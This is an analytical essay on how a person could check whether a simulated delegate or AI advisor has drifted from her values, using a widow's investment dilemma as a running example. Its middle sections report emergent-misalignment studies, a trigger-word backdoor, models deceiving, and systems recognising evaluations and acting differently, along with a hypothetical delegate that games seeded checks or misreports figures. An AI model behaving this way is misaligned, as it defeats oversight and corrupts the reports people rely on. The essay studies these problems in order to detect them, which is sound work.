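Tests that force a choice every time may also make a person's answers look incoherent even though their values are not. Queloz uses Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. If careers in philosophy and consulting are on a par for someone, a slightly higher salary would improve the consulting job without making it better than philosophy.

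This makes it hard to interpret the results in *Incoherent Values?*, where Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested 16 configurations of language models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had the models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models met this standard in 59.5% of cases, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, met it in 80.1%. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

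The models with reasoning scored highest on outcomes about lives and species, at 89%, but scored 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in the texts they learned from. The low scores could mean that the models handle these subjects badly, or that the values involved cannot be ranked in a single order. The widow would face the same uncertainty if her delegate became incoherent only when she asked about future people.

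Pluralism about values can explain why a delegate regrets the plan it rejected, but not why it firmly recommends the other plan when the widow reads out the options in a different order. Tests of order and wording are therefore the safest to rely on. The validity of tests that require one principle to cover every case depends much more on whether pluralism is true.

### The case for reflective equilibrium

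Many philosophers still think that people should try to make their values fit together. In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person starts with her judgements about particular cases, preferring those she makes calmly and with nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements fit.

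The best argument for this method is that conflicts between values often reveal mistakes. Some people once believed both that all human beings have equal worth and that slavery was acceptable. If they had treated this as one more tragic conflict between values, they would have had no reason to change their minds. Someone using the method could also finish with several principles and the belief that they sometimes conflict, rather than a single master principle, and Queloz could accept that. In another paper from 2025, Queloz identifies five reasons for making thought systematic and argues that the same reasons should determine how systematic to make it.

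Unlike the bare tests, reflective equilibrium starts from judgements the widow already has some reason to trust. But people who start from different judgements can reach different equilibria. The method could support either of the two opposed rankings, depending on how strongly a person initially feels about people alive today.

So it matters whose judgements the delegate uses. It starts with 100 of the widow's. In year 50 it gives up one that conflicts with the other 99, and in year 80 it gives up another that conflicts with the remaining 98 and a new one it has formed. Each revision may be sensible given the judgements the delegate holds at the time. But after a thousand years, it could have a perfectly coherent set of values that includes none of hers.

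She can guard against this by writing down her judgements, and how sure she is of each, before the delegate begins, then comparing them with its final principles. She has little to worry about if it has given up five judgements that she held weakly, but if it has given up her firmest ones, she has a reason to distrust it, however well its new values fit together. She can't just count the losses, though, because someone who grew up in a slave-owning society might have had to give up many firm convictions to improve.

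## Comparing the answers of several copies

The widow could run several delegates and compare their answers. A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested running many copies with slightly randomised starting conditions, some for a week and others for up to ten thousand years. The original person would learn how closely the copies agreed before reading any of their answers. The commenter expected to worry less about the answer if they agreed closely.

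It makes sense for the widow to measure agreement first, because she might otherwise dismiss the copies whose advice she dislikes. She also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer, since one copy may tell her to invest for 90 years and another for 100. If the copies that thought for up to fifty years agree and those that thought for longer disagree, she has some reason to prefer the answer shared by the first group, although the copies that ran longer may have noticed something the others missed.

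### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the widow has eleven possible plans for her money and only one is right by her standards. Each copy independently has a 20% chance of drifting, and a drifted copy picks one of the ten wrong plans at random. She runs three copies, and all three recommend the same plan.

- The chance that all three stay faithful, and so agree on the right plan, is 0.8³, or 51.2%.
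- The chance that all three drift is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The second and third copies then match the first only if each happens to pick the same one of ten wrong plans, which has a chance of 1 in 100. So the copies agree on a wrong plan 0.008% of the time.
- Altogether they agree 51.208% of the time. The share of those cases in which they are wrong is 0.008/51.208, or about 0.02%.

A single copy would be wrong 20% of the time, so two more copies have made the answer more than a thousand times safer.

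*Shared drift* is drift that affects every copy in the same way because they share a starting point or setting. For example, each might live alone in an identical simulated house and gradually lose interest in living people. Suppose there is a 20% chance that shared drift leads all the copies to choose the same wrong plan, and an 80% chance that everything works as before.

- A single copy is wrong if there is shared drift, or if there is none and it drifts by itself. The chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%.
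- Three copies agree on the right plan only if there is no shared drift and all of them stay faithful. The chance is 0.8 × 0.512, or about 41%.
- They agree on a wrong plan whenever there is shared drift, and very rarely by coincidence. The chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00008, or about 20%.
- If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore about 20/(20 + 41), or 33%.

With ten copies, the chance that they agree on the right plan falls to 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰, or 8.6%, while the chance that they agree on a wrong one is still 20%. If all ten agree, the probability that they are wrong is 20/28.6, or about 70%.

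| Number of copies, all agreeing | Chance they are wrong, independent drift only | Chance they are wrong, with shared drift added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.0004% | 38% |
| 10 | practically zero | 70% |

Without shared drift, all ten copies would stay faithful only 11% of the time, so the widow should expect at least one to stray. Copies that share the same drift always agree, so ten identical answers are better explained by shared drift than by ten faithful copies.

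If s is the chance of shared drift, d is each copy's own chance of drifting and n is the number of copies, then for three or more copies the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is very nearly

s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)ⁿ].

This is at least s, because (1 − d)ⁿ is at most 1. If the copies hardly ever drift individually, it stays close to s however many she runs, and she learns almost nothing about shared drift from their agreement.

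The widow still gains by running ten copies, because they disagree about 71% of the time. In this model, any disagreement rules out shared drift, and the most common answer is then almost certainly right. Agreement among eight of the ten should therefore reassure her much more than agreement among all ten. This depends partly on the assumption that shared drift always affects every copy. If it affects each copy with a probability of 90% and the rest give other answers, the shared answer is wrong about 14% of the time when eight copies agree and about 45% of the time when all ten do, so unanimous agreement is still the less reassuring result.

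In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues did a similar calculation for police line-ups. They assumed that a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, they assumed, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether guilty or innocent. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the suspect's guilt 95% certain. If only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are less convincing than three. Gunn and colleagues think this supports a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, a Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty.

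The 20% figures for the widow's copies are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But researchers have measured how often separate programs and AI models fail together on questions with known answers.

### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. This works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the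 experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once.

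About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct with exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they warned that other programs might behave differently. In their experiment, joint failures occurred in only about one case in 800.

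Cheap code from language models has revived interest in this method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But language models share many errors. The closest parallel to the widow's copies is a single model answering the same question repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers to each of a set of difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, the answers mostly agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the agreed answer was wrong.

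Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more overlap in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar overlap of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

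Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Adding more models like these could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so any mistake that most people make would count as correct.

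These models had different makers but probably learned from much of the same text. Copies of the widow would start with identical brains and the same seventy years of memories, so they may make the same errors even more often.

Some shared errors show up as contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, neither contradicts itself. Likewise, ten delegates that have drifted in the same direction could all agree without any of them contradicting itself.

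### Making the copies differ

A cause produces shared drift only if it acts on every copy. If the widow varies it between copies, its effects will show up as disagreement. Suppose half of her copies live alone and the other half in a busy town with friends. If loneliness weakens their concern for living people, the solitary copies will tend to recommend investing and the sociable ones won't. She would then know that the recommendation depends on whether a copy has company, and she probably doesn't think being lonely is a reason to invest.

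She can do the same with the order of arguments. An old objection to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is that people might come to believe almost anything depending on which arguments they hear first, and perhaps on their mood. A copy that starts with the children the charity could save this year may treat every later argument about the future as an excuse for keeping the money, while one that starts with how many people have yet to be born may find giving now short-sighted. A defender of the proposal replied that people dislike having values that depend on such accidents, so once they know about the effect, they will keep reflecting until the order stops mattering.

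The widow can test this by giving each copy the same arguments in a random order. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so she can try only a small sample, but thirty copies would probably be enough to reveal a strong effect. She could also have some copies begin with general principles and others with particular cases.

All these copies still have her temperament and upbringing. To remove those common causes, she would need delegates made from other people. But a delegate made from a stranger starts with that stranger's values, so if it disagrees with hers, each may still be faithful to the person it was made from. If she accepts only what all the delegates recommend, her promise to the charity and her gratitude to the nurse will be left out, because nobody else has any reason to share them. The more varied the group, the less its common answer reflects what she cares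 about. This happens even with copies of herself from different ages, since a copy from age thirty would not know the nurse.

Some causes would affect any group of simulated people. For example, delegates made from a hundred different people could all realise that they are living in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano thought this realisation might shift a delegate's values.

### When very different delegates agree

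Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about convergence. He discusses Carl Shulman's plan to train AI systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about cases, while others might prefer simple theories. He argues that if very different approaches led to similar answers, that would be evidence that they were finding the truth.

Under the model, he is right as long as the variety removes common causes. If it cuts the chance of shared drift from 20% to 2%, three delegates that agree are wrong only about 4% of the time. The widow can't measure this reduction, though, because two delegates can look very different and still be subject to the same influence. Many societies with different religions and laws once accepted slavery, but their agreement wasn't independent confirmation, because in all of them the people who made the laws profited from it. Delegates might also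 converge on a simple theory just because simple theories make hard decisions easier.

If there are moral facts that hold for everyone, strangers who agree with the widow's delegate give her some reason to think it has found one. She learns much less from their agreement if the right answer to the question depends on her own commitments.

### When the copies keep disagreeing

Disagreement proves that some delegate is wrong only if there is a single right answer. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree. Copies of one person could disagree in the same way. If all of the widow's copies have reasoned well, but half recommend giving now and half recommend investing, her values may not determine which plan is better.

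She would still learn something useful from such a split. If none of her copies wants to burn the money, she can rule that out with more confidence than she can choose between the remaining plans. Coherent extrapolated volition applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. On another view, several outcomes could all be good, so people could be content with whichever one an honest run produced. That view is reassuring only if the copies disagree because the question is open. A split could also mean that half of them have drifted, and the widow cannot tell from the split alone which explanation is right.

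If the widow still needs one answer, she has to combine the different ones. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author discuss the philosopher David Sobel's objection that idealised versions of a person at different times may give conflicting advice. They consider a parliament in which versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote on choices and trade with one another. The widow's copies might agree to give half the money now and invest the rest. They concede that the members would have to be chosen carefully, because if most possible paths would drive the person mad, a parliament picked at random would have a mad majority.

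## Mixing checkable tasks in with the value questions

Comparing copies still leaves the widow with answers that she can't check. She could add *seeded tasks*, which are tasks whose answers she already knows, placed among questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose she sends her delegate 60 items. Ten are questions about how she should weigh future people, risk and old promises. The other 50 are tasks like finding the error in a charity's accounts or giving the result of a medical trial, and she keeps the right answers hidden from the delegate. She marks the 50 and uses the score to decide how far to trust the other ten answers.

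Companies mix checkable tasks into the work of people they pay online for small jobs, such as labelling photographs. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) describes "gold" tasks with known answers as a common way to measure workers' performance and the quality of the data. A worker who mislabels photographs that the company has already labelled is probably mislabelling the others too. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* discusses a drawback, which is that a worker can label only so many photographs, so each one with a known label takes the place of one that the company needs labelled. A simulated delegate with a thousand years to spare should have time for both the checkable tasks and the value questions.

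Computer scientists also plant known answers to catch machines that skip their work. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) considers projects that split a huge calculation among many computers and pay the owners. Suppose the organiser knows the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and wants the input. All the possible inputs have to be tried, so each participant gets a share of them. Almost every share contains nothing of interest, so a participant could do no work, report that it found nothing and collect the money. To prevent this, the organiser picks some inputs from each share, computes their outputs and adds these to the list of outputs to look for. A participant that tries only half of its inputs has about a (1/2)^n chance of finding all n planted ones, which is less than one in a thousand if n is 10.

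This works because a single search covers the planted inputs and the real one. As long as the participant doesn't know how many inputs the organiser planted, it can't find those and skip the rest. The widow's 50 tasks and ten questions aren't connected in this way. Her delegate finds the error in the accounts by adding up columns, but it can't work out how much future people matter that way.

### Inferring drift from a score

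Suppose the widow thinks there is a 30% chance that her delegate has drifted. She expects a faithful delegate to get 99% of the seeded tasks right and a drifted one 90%. Her delegate gets all 50 right.

- A faithful delegate does this with probability 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.
- A drifted delegate does it with probability 0.90^50, or about 0.5%.
- By Bayes' rule, the odds of drift fall from 0.3/0.7 to (0.3/0.7) × (0.00515/0.605), or about 0.0037. The chance of drift is now about 0.4%.

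This is a very good result for an afternoon of marking, but it depends on her guess that drift lowers accuracy to 90%. The table shows the results for other guesses.

| Accuracy of a drifted delegate | Chance that it gets all 50 right | Chance of drift after 50 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 5% |
| 98% | 36% | 21% |
| 99% (no effect) | 61% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 40% |

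If drift has no effect on accuracy, the chance of drift stays at 30% however many answers are right. In the last row, drifted delegates are more accurate than faithful ones, so a perfect score raises the chance that the delegate has drifted. This could happen because a delegate that thinks for longer gets more practice and has more time to drift.

The widow doesn't know which row she is in. Suppose she thinks drift is equally likely to lower accuracy to 90% or to have no effect on it. Fifty right answers nearly rule out a delegate whose drift lowered its accuracy, but they can't distinguish a delegate whose drift had no effect on accuracy from a faithful one. The chance of drift falls to about 18%, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. To get it down to 1%, she would have to be about 98% sure beforehand that drift harms performance. More seeded tasks can't make her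 surer of that, and she would need to know how values and performance are connected.

### Failing minds and changed ends

Some problems with a delegate would clearly lower its score. A delegate that had gone mad from thinking alone, as Wei Dai feared, would probably struggle with the accounts. Seeded tasks should also expose a delegate that has stopped checking its work out of boredom, or one that has forgotten how to read a medical trial after 300 years without practice.

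If the delegate gets five of the 50 tasks wrong, the first calculation raises the chance of drift from 30% to 99.8%. That is too high, because the calculation ignores the possibility that the delegate's values are intact but its mind has got worse. Even then, the widow should distrust the other ten answers, because they also required attention and sound reasoning.

She can also catch some dishonesty. If a delegate makes things up to save effort throughout the list, the tasks she can check will expose it. To catch a delegate with an agenda, she can include tasks whose honest answers it would dislike. For example, she could ask what a certain old fund earned, knowing that it earned 1.5% a year, too little to justify investing her fortune for a century. A delegate that badly wants the money to reach the future might report 2.5%.

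None of this catches a delegate that works well and tells the truth but doesn't want what she wants. The drifted delegate, which no longer discounts future lives, believes its own advice to invest and has no reason to do badly on the 50 tasks. Likewise, the woman who reversed her politics could presumably do her accounts whichever life she had led.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Values and performance may still be connected. The best-known evidence of a connection comes from language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on new examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote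 insecure code more than 80% of the time.

Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI judge rated 20% of its answers as misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same sort of training. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They had selected the eight questions, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance.

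Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responded to the apparent intention behind the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how this could happen if the model treats the bad examples as evidence about what kind of author it is supposed to be. It uses this picture of the author for everything it writes, so its behaviour changes everywhere. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that carried the broad misalignment. When they removed it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero.

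This is encouraging for the widow, because a fault that anyone could find by inspecting the code went together with a broad change in behaviour. But she needs good work to be a sign of good values, and a delegate with bad values may still do good work, even if bad work is a sign of bad values. The same experiment on Qwen gives her a reason to worry about this. When the researchers added the pattern to the original model, which they had not fine-tuned or otherwise taught to do anything badly, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

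Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, come closest to measuring what she needs. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. They express the change as a *shift*, where 0 means the model behaves as before and 1 means it now misbehaves every time. They tested capability separately, with questions on science, arithmetic and following instructions.

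The table gives the averages for four of the models. The last column repeats the widow's calculation, assuming drift would change her delegate's 99% accuracy by as many points as fine-tuning changed each model's capability. This assumption is crude, but the results give some idea of how much a perfect score might be worth.

| Model | Shift in bad behaviour | Change in capability | Chance of drift after 50 right answers |
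|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 points | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 points | 37% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 points | 33% |

Seeded tasks would work well only if her delegate resembled Ministral. Even for Ministral, Domingues and colleagues warn that part of the measured misbehaviour may come from lost ability rather than a changed disposition. So the tasks may work best where the problem is partly lost ability. If her delegate resembled Qwen3-32B, a perfect score would make her slightly more suspicious.

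All eight models also gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning. The drop was 13 percentage points in Qwen3-32B but less than one point in Gemma-4-31B. With a drop as large as Qwen3-32B's, the widow might notice rambling even if the score looked fine. But Domingues and colleagues consider the loss of coherence a side effect of fine-tuning, and its size didn't consistently follow the change in behaviour.

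Tests of honesty look more useful than tests of skill. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on most kinds of behaviour, but its shift in deception was 0.425. Each deception question gave the model a chance to mislead somebody, and the judges compared its answer with a known fact. The widow could write seeded tasks like that. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that the resulting model scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

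A ten-point drop is large enough to help the widow detect drift. Suppose faithful and drifted delegates gave honest answers at those two rates. If she asked 50 such questions and got 28 honest answers, the chance of drift would fall from 30% to about 14%. With 113 honest answers out of 200, it would be below 1%.

It is unclear how general these results are. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if somebody betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it completed the sentence with "end the friendship", and after training on insecure code, with "track them down and confront them with a gun". Among the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the two newest changed least, though one of them may have an architecture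 that this kind of fine-tuning barely affects.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. Misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned to write insecure code by the eighth of 40 steps but was not yet misaligned. By the end of training it was misaligned, but a tester who looked only at its code would have seen no difference. A score on the coding task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. Betley and colleagues, who studied a smaller model, had doubted that this would work.

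A model's misalignment can also appear only in response to certain questions. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request. They also found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format resembling the training data, such as code. The widow's delegate might likewise behave as expected on every subject except future people. Fifty tasks about accounts and medical trials would then miss the problem, so she should include some tasks close to the subjects where she fears drift.

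The comparison with a simulated person also has limits. Researchers altered these models quickly, with examples of bad conduct, and the resulting answers were often obviously bad. If the widow's delegate told her that AI should enslave humans, she would know something was wrong without seeded tasks. She is more worried about values that change slowly, for reasons that seem good at the time, and no experiment on emergent misalignment has tested that.

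### Choosing a reasoner by its record

Instead of checking one delegate after it has finished, people could use checkable tasks to choose whom to ask. This is Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising way to get good philosophy from AI. It has three steps:

1. Train several superintelligent systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, meaning different rules for forming beliefs, for example about how far to sacrifice fit with the data for a simpler theory.
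2. Find out which constitutions do best on questions with verifiable answers, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put the unverifiable questions to the winners and trust what they answer.

The plan assumes that good reasoning on one kind of question carries over to the other. Bentham's Bulldog points to some precedent in evolution, which selected people for having children, yet they ended up able to do philosophy. That ability came with a general capacity to reason. The plan would remove a system that jumps to conclusions in physics, and such a system would probably do the same in ethics.

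Bentham's Bulldog also gives the main objection. Getting moral questions right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which careful thought alone may not supply. Success in physics may also come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, which might be the wrong skill for ethics.

Suppose 100 systems take part. Half start out giving less weight to a life in a hundred years than to a life today, and half don't. This difference doesn't affect their proofs or forecasts. If the widow keeps the ten with the highest scores, she should expect about five from each half. Those ten are excellent reasoners, but they still disagree about her fortune for the same reason the original hundred did.

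It would be worse if the tests favoured one side by accident. A strong preference for simple theories might help delegates pass tests in physics, and those that passed would then apply it to ethics. They might decide that the widow's promise and the nurse don't matter in themselves, as did the delegate that reduced all her concerns to saving lives. The tests would have selected for a change in values that she might well consider drift.

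Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might give it generally accurate intuitions. Human intuitions often fail because of known biases. For instance, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence could presumably avoid this. He also suggests combining the views of several winning systems, so that the peculiarities of one constitution would do less damage.

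The reply about scale is partly right. Somebody who feels the same about 2,000 deaths and 9,600 deaths is making a mistake that also affects checkable work, so it makes sense to prefer a reasoner who doesn't make it. But the widow can understand both numbers perfectly and still discount future lives by 1% a year. She wants to know whether that discount is a bias, and she can't find out from a forecast or proof. Combining the winners doesn't help much either if they all won because of the same preference for simplicity.

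Bentham's Bulldog grants that the plan might fail, but thinks it gets people about as close as they can get. He finds it hard to see what could reassure anyone if systems that reason well about everything else can't be trusted on philosophy. A good record is certainly worth having for the factual side of moral questions, but it gives the widow much less help in choosing between starting points that don't affect the record.

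### When the delegate recognises the seeded tasks

So far the delegate has treated all 60 items alike. If it can pick out the 50 that the widow is able to mark, her method has the same weakness as a spot check whose sample the delegate knows in advance. Suppose a drifted delegate gets 90% of tasks right when it doesn't recognise them as checks, but it recognises nine in ten of the seeded tasks and does those as well as a faithful delegate would. Its accuracy on the seeded tasks rises to 98.1%. Fifty right answers then lower the chance of drift from 30% to about 21%, compared with 0.4% if it recognised none of the tasks.

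Current AI systems often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but Anthropic's own audits looked for cases where it did, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how large this effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

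The widow's method could still work if the delegate suspected it was being tested. A delegate that thought every item might be a test would have to be careful with all of them, and people who mark gold tasks rely on this. The method becomes less reliable when the delegate suspects some items more than others, and the widow's items are easy to tell apart. She could already have the answer to a question about an error in the accounts, but not to one about how much future people matter.

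She can disguise the tasks to some extent. If she already needs the delegate to estimate the cost of saving a life, she can include a few charities whose costs she has established, and the delegate will find it hard to guess which ones. This protects the factual parts of its answer. To hide tests among the value questions, she would need answers to some of them in advance, and the only answers she could use are her own.

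## Auditing the steps of the deliberation

The widow has been checking the delegate's answers, but for value questions she has nothing to check them against. She could look instead at how the delegate reached them. Nobody could tell how the woman who reversed her politics changed her mind just from her vote at fifty-five, but a diary of those thirty years would have shown it.

In a *step audit*, an inspector receives a record of the stages of a deliberation and gives a verdict on each one instead of on the final answer. The inspector needs to know only whether the delegate had a good reason to change its mind in a particular year, not how much future people matter.

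### What the record contains

Suppose the widow's delegate thinks for a thousand years and writes an entry whenever its views change. Each entry describes the change and its cause, which may be a new fact, an argument or an experience, though sometimes the delegate can report only that a judgement has changed.

| Year | Recorded cause | Change | What the inspector asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fact: the charity now saves a life for £4,000, not £5,000 | Giving now looks better | Is it true? |
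| 40 | Argument: distance in time is like distance in space | Discount rate falls from 1% to 0.95% | Did the widow accept the premises, and does the conclusion follow? |
| 75 | Experience: a year in a simulated city that an old trust fund rebuilt after a flood | More confidence that funds last | Would she have agreed to this experience, and is it evidence? |
| 112 | None | The promise to the charity no longer seems binding | What happened? |

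A stage passes if the widow accepts the recorded cause as a reason for changing her mind and the change is no bigger than that cause justifies. The entry for year 3 passes once somebody has checked the figure. The entry for year 75 should fail, because a simulated city can't show how long real funds last. The entry for year 112 fails because it gives no reason. The widow can then restore the delegate to its state before the failed stage and let it continue from there, which nobody could do with a living person.

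If the delegate thinks 10,000 words a day, it will produce 3.65 billion words in a thousand years. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 83 years to read them all. The widow is seventy, so she would have to rely on the delegate's own summaries or on other readers. Hired inspectors would bring their own values. She might prefer to assign each entry to a fresh copy of herself that reads for one day and then stops. A day's reading is unlikely to change the copy's values much, although the copy would share whatever blind spots she has.

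### Why a step may be easier to judge

The widow may not understand a conclusion that took a thousand years to reach, but a single stage usually adds one consideration to what she or the previous inspector already understood. In the terms Yudkowsky used for extrapolated wishes, the distance at each stage is short. She can also use an audit to find where a deliberation went wrong. If she sees only the advice to invest, she can accept or reject it, but if she finds the mistake about the simulated city, she can have the delegate correct it and see whether the advice changes.

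*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) measured this advantage in mathematics. The researchers trained two AI graders to choose the best of many solutions that a language model had written to the same problem. One grader learned only from whether the final answers were right, and the other learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. On 500 test problems, with up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, the grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the grader trained on answers. AI systems have since far exceeded both scores, but the explanation for the gap still holds. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a grader that learns only from answers will learn to reward it.

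The researchers could tell that feedback on steps helped because they knew the answers to the 500 problems. Nobody could run the same experiment on advice about future people. Auditing each step is also enough in mathematics, because a proof is valid if all its steps are. This doesn't hold for changes in values, since a person can find each change acceptable and still be horrified by the end result.

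### When every step passes

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, described how this could happen to him. One of the improvements that coherent extrapolated volition assumes, according to Arbital, is a better ability to modify oneself. Armstrong imagined using that ability repeatedly:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
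3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds that sentience has no clear boundary, so he includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds that life has no clear boundary either, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 can see beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve whatever remains.

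Yudkowsky replied by imagining a young AI that accepts this as an example of what not to do, then asks its programmer which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The people who answered disagreed about which step that was. One thought the first step was already wrong, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another rejected the move to equal concern for all sentient creatures, and a third thought Armstrong 4 should have valued creatures by degrees, since a blurred boundary does not make everything on both sides equal. Someone else pointed out that "worthwhile" just means valuable, so Armstrong 5 had decided to value valuable things. One commenter accepted everything up to the sixth stage and objected only to the last.

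This is discouraging for anyone planning to audit a thousand years of thought, because these inspectors had only seven short entries to read and already knew that the chain ended badly. But each inspector found a fault, and any one of their objections would have stopped the chain before Armstrong 7. Another commenter said that the reasoning at each step, rather than the strangeness of the conclusion, would make him virtually certain that something had gone wrong. A strict inspector might do well against arguments of this quality.

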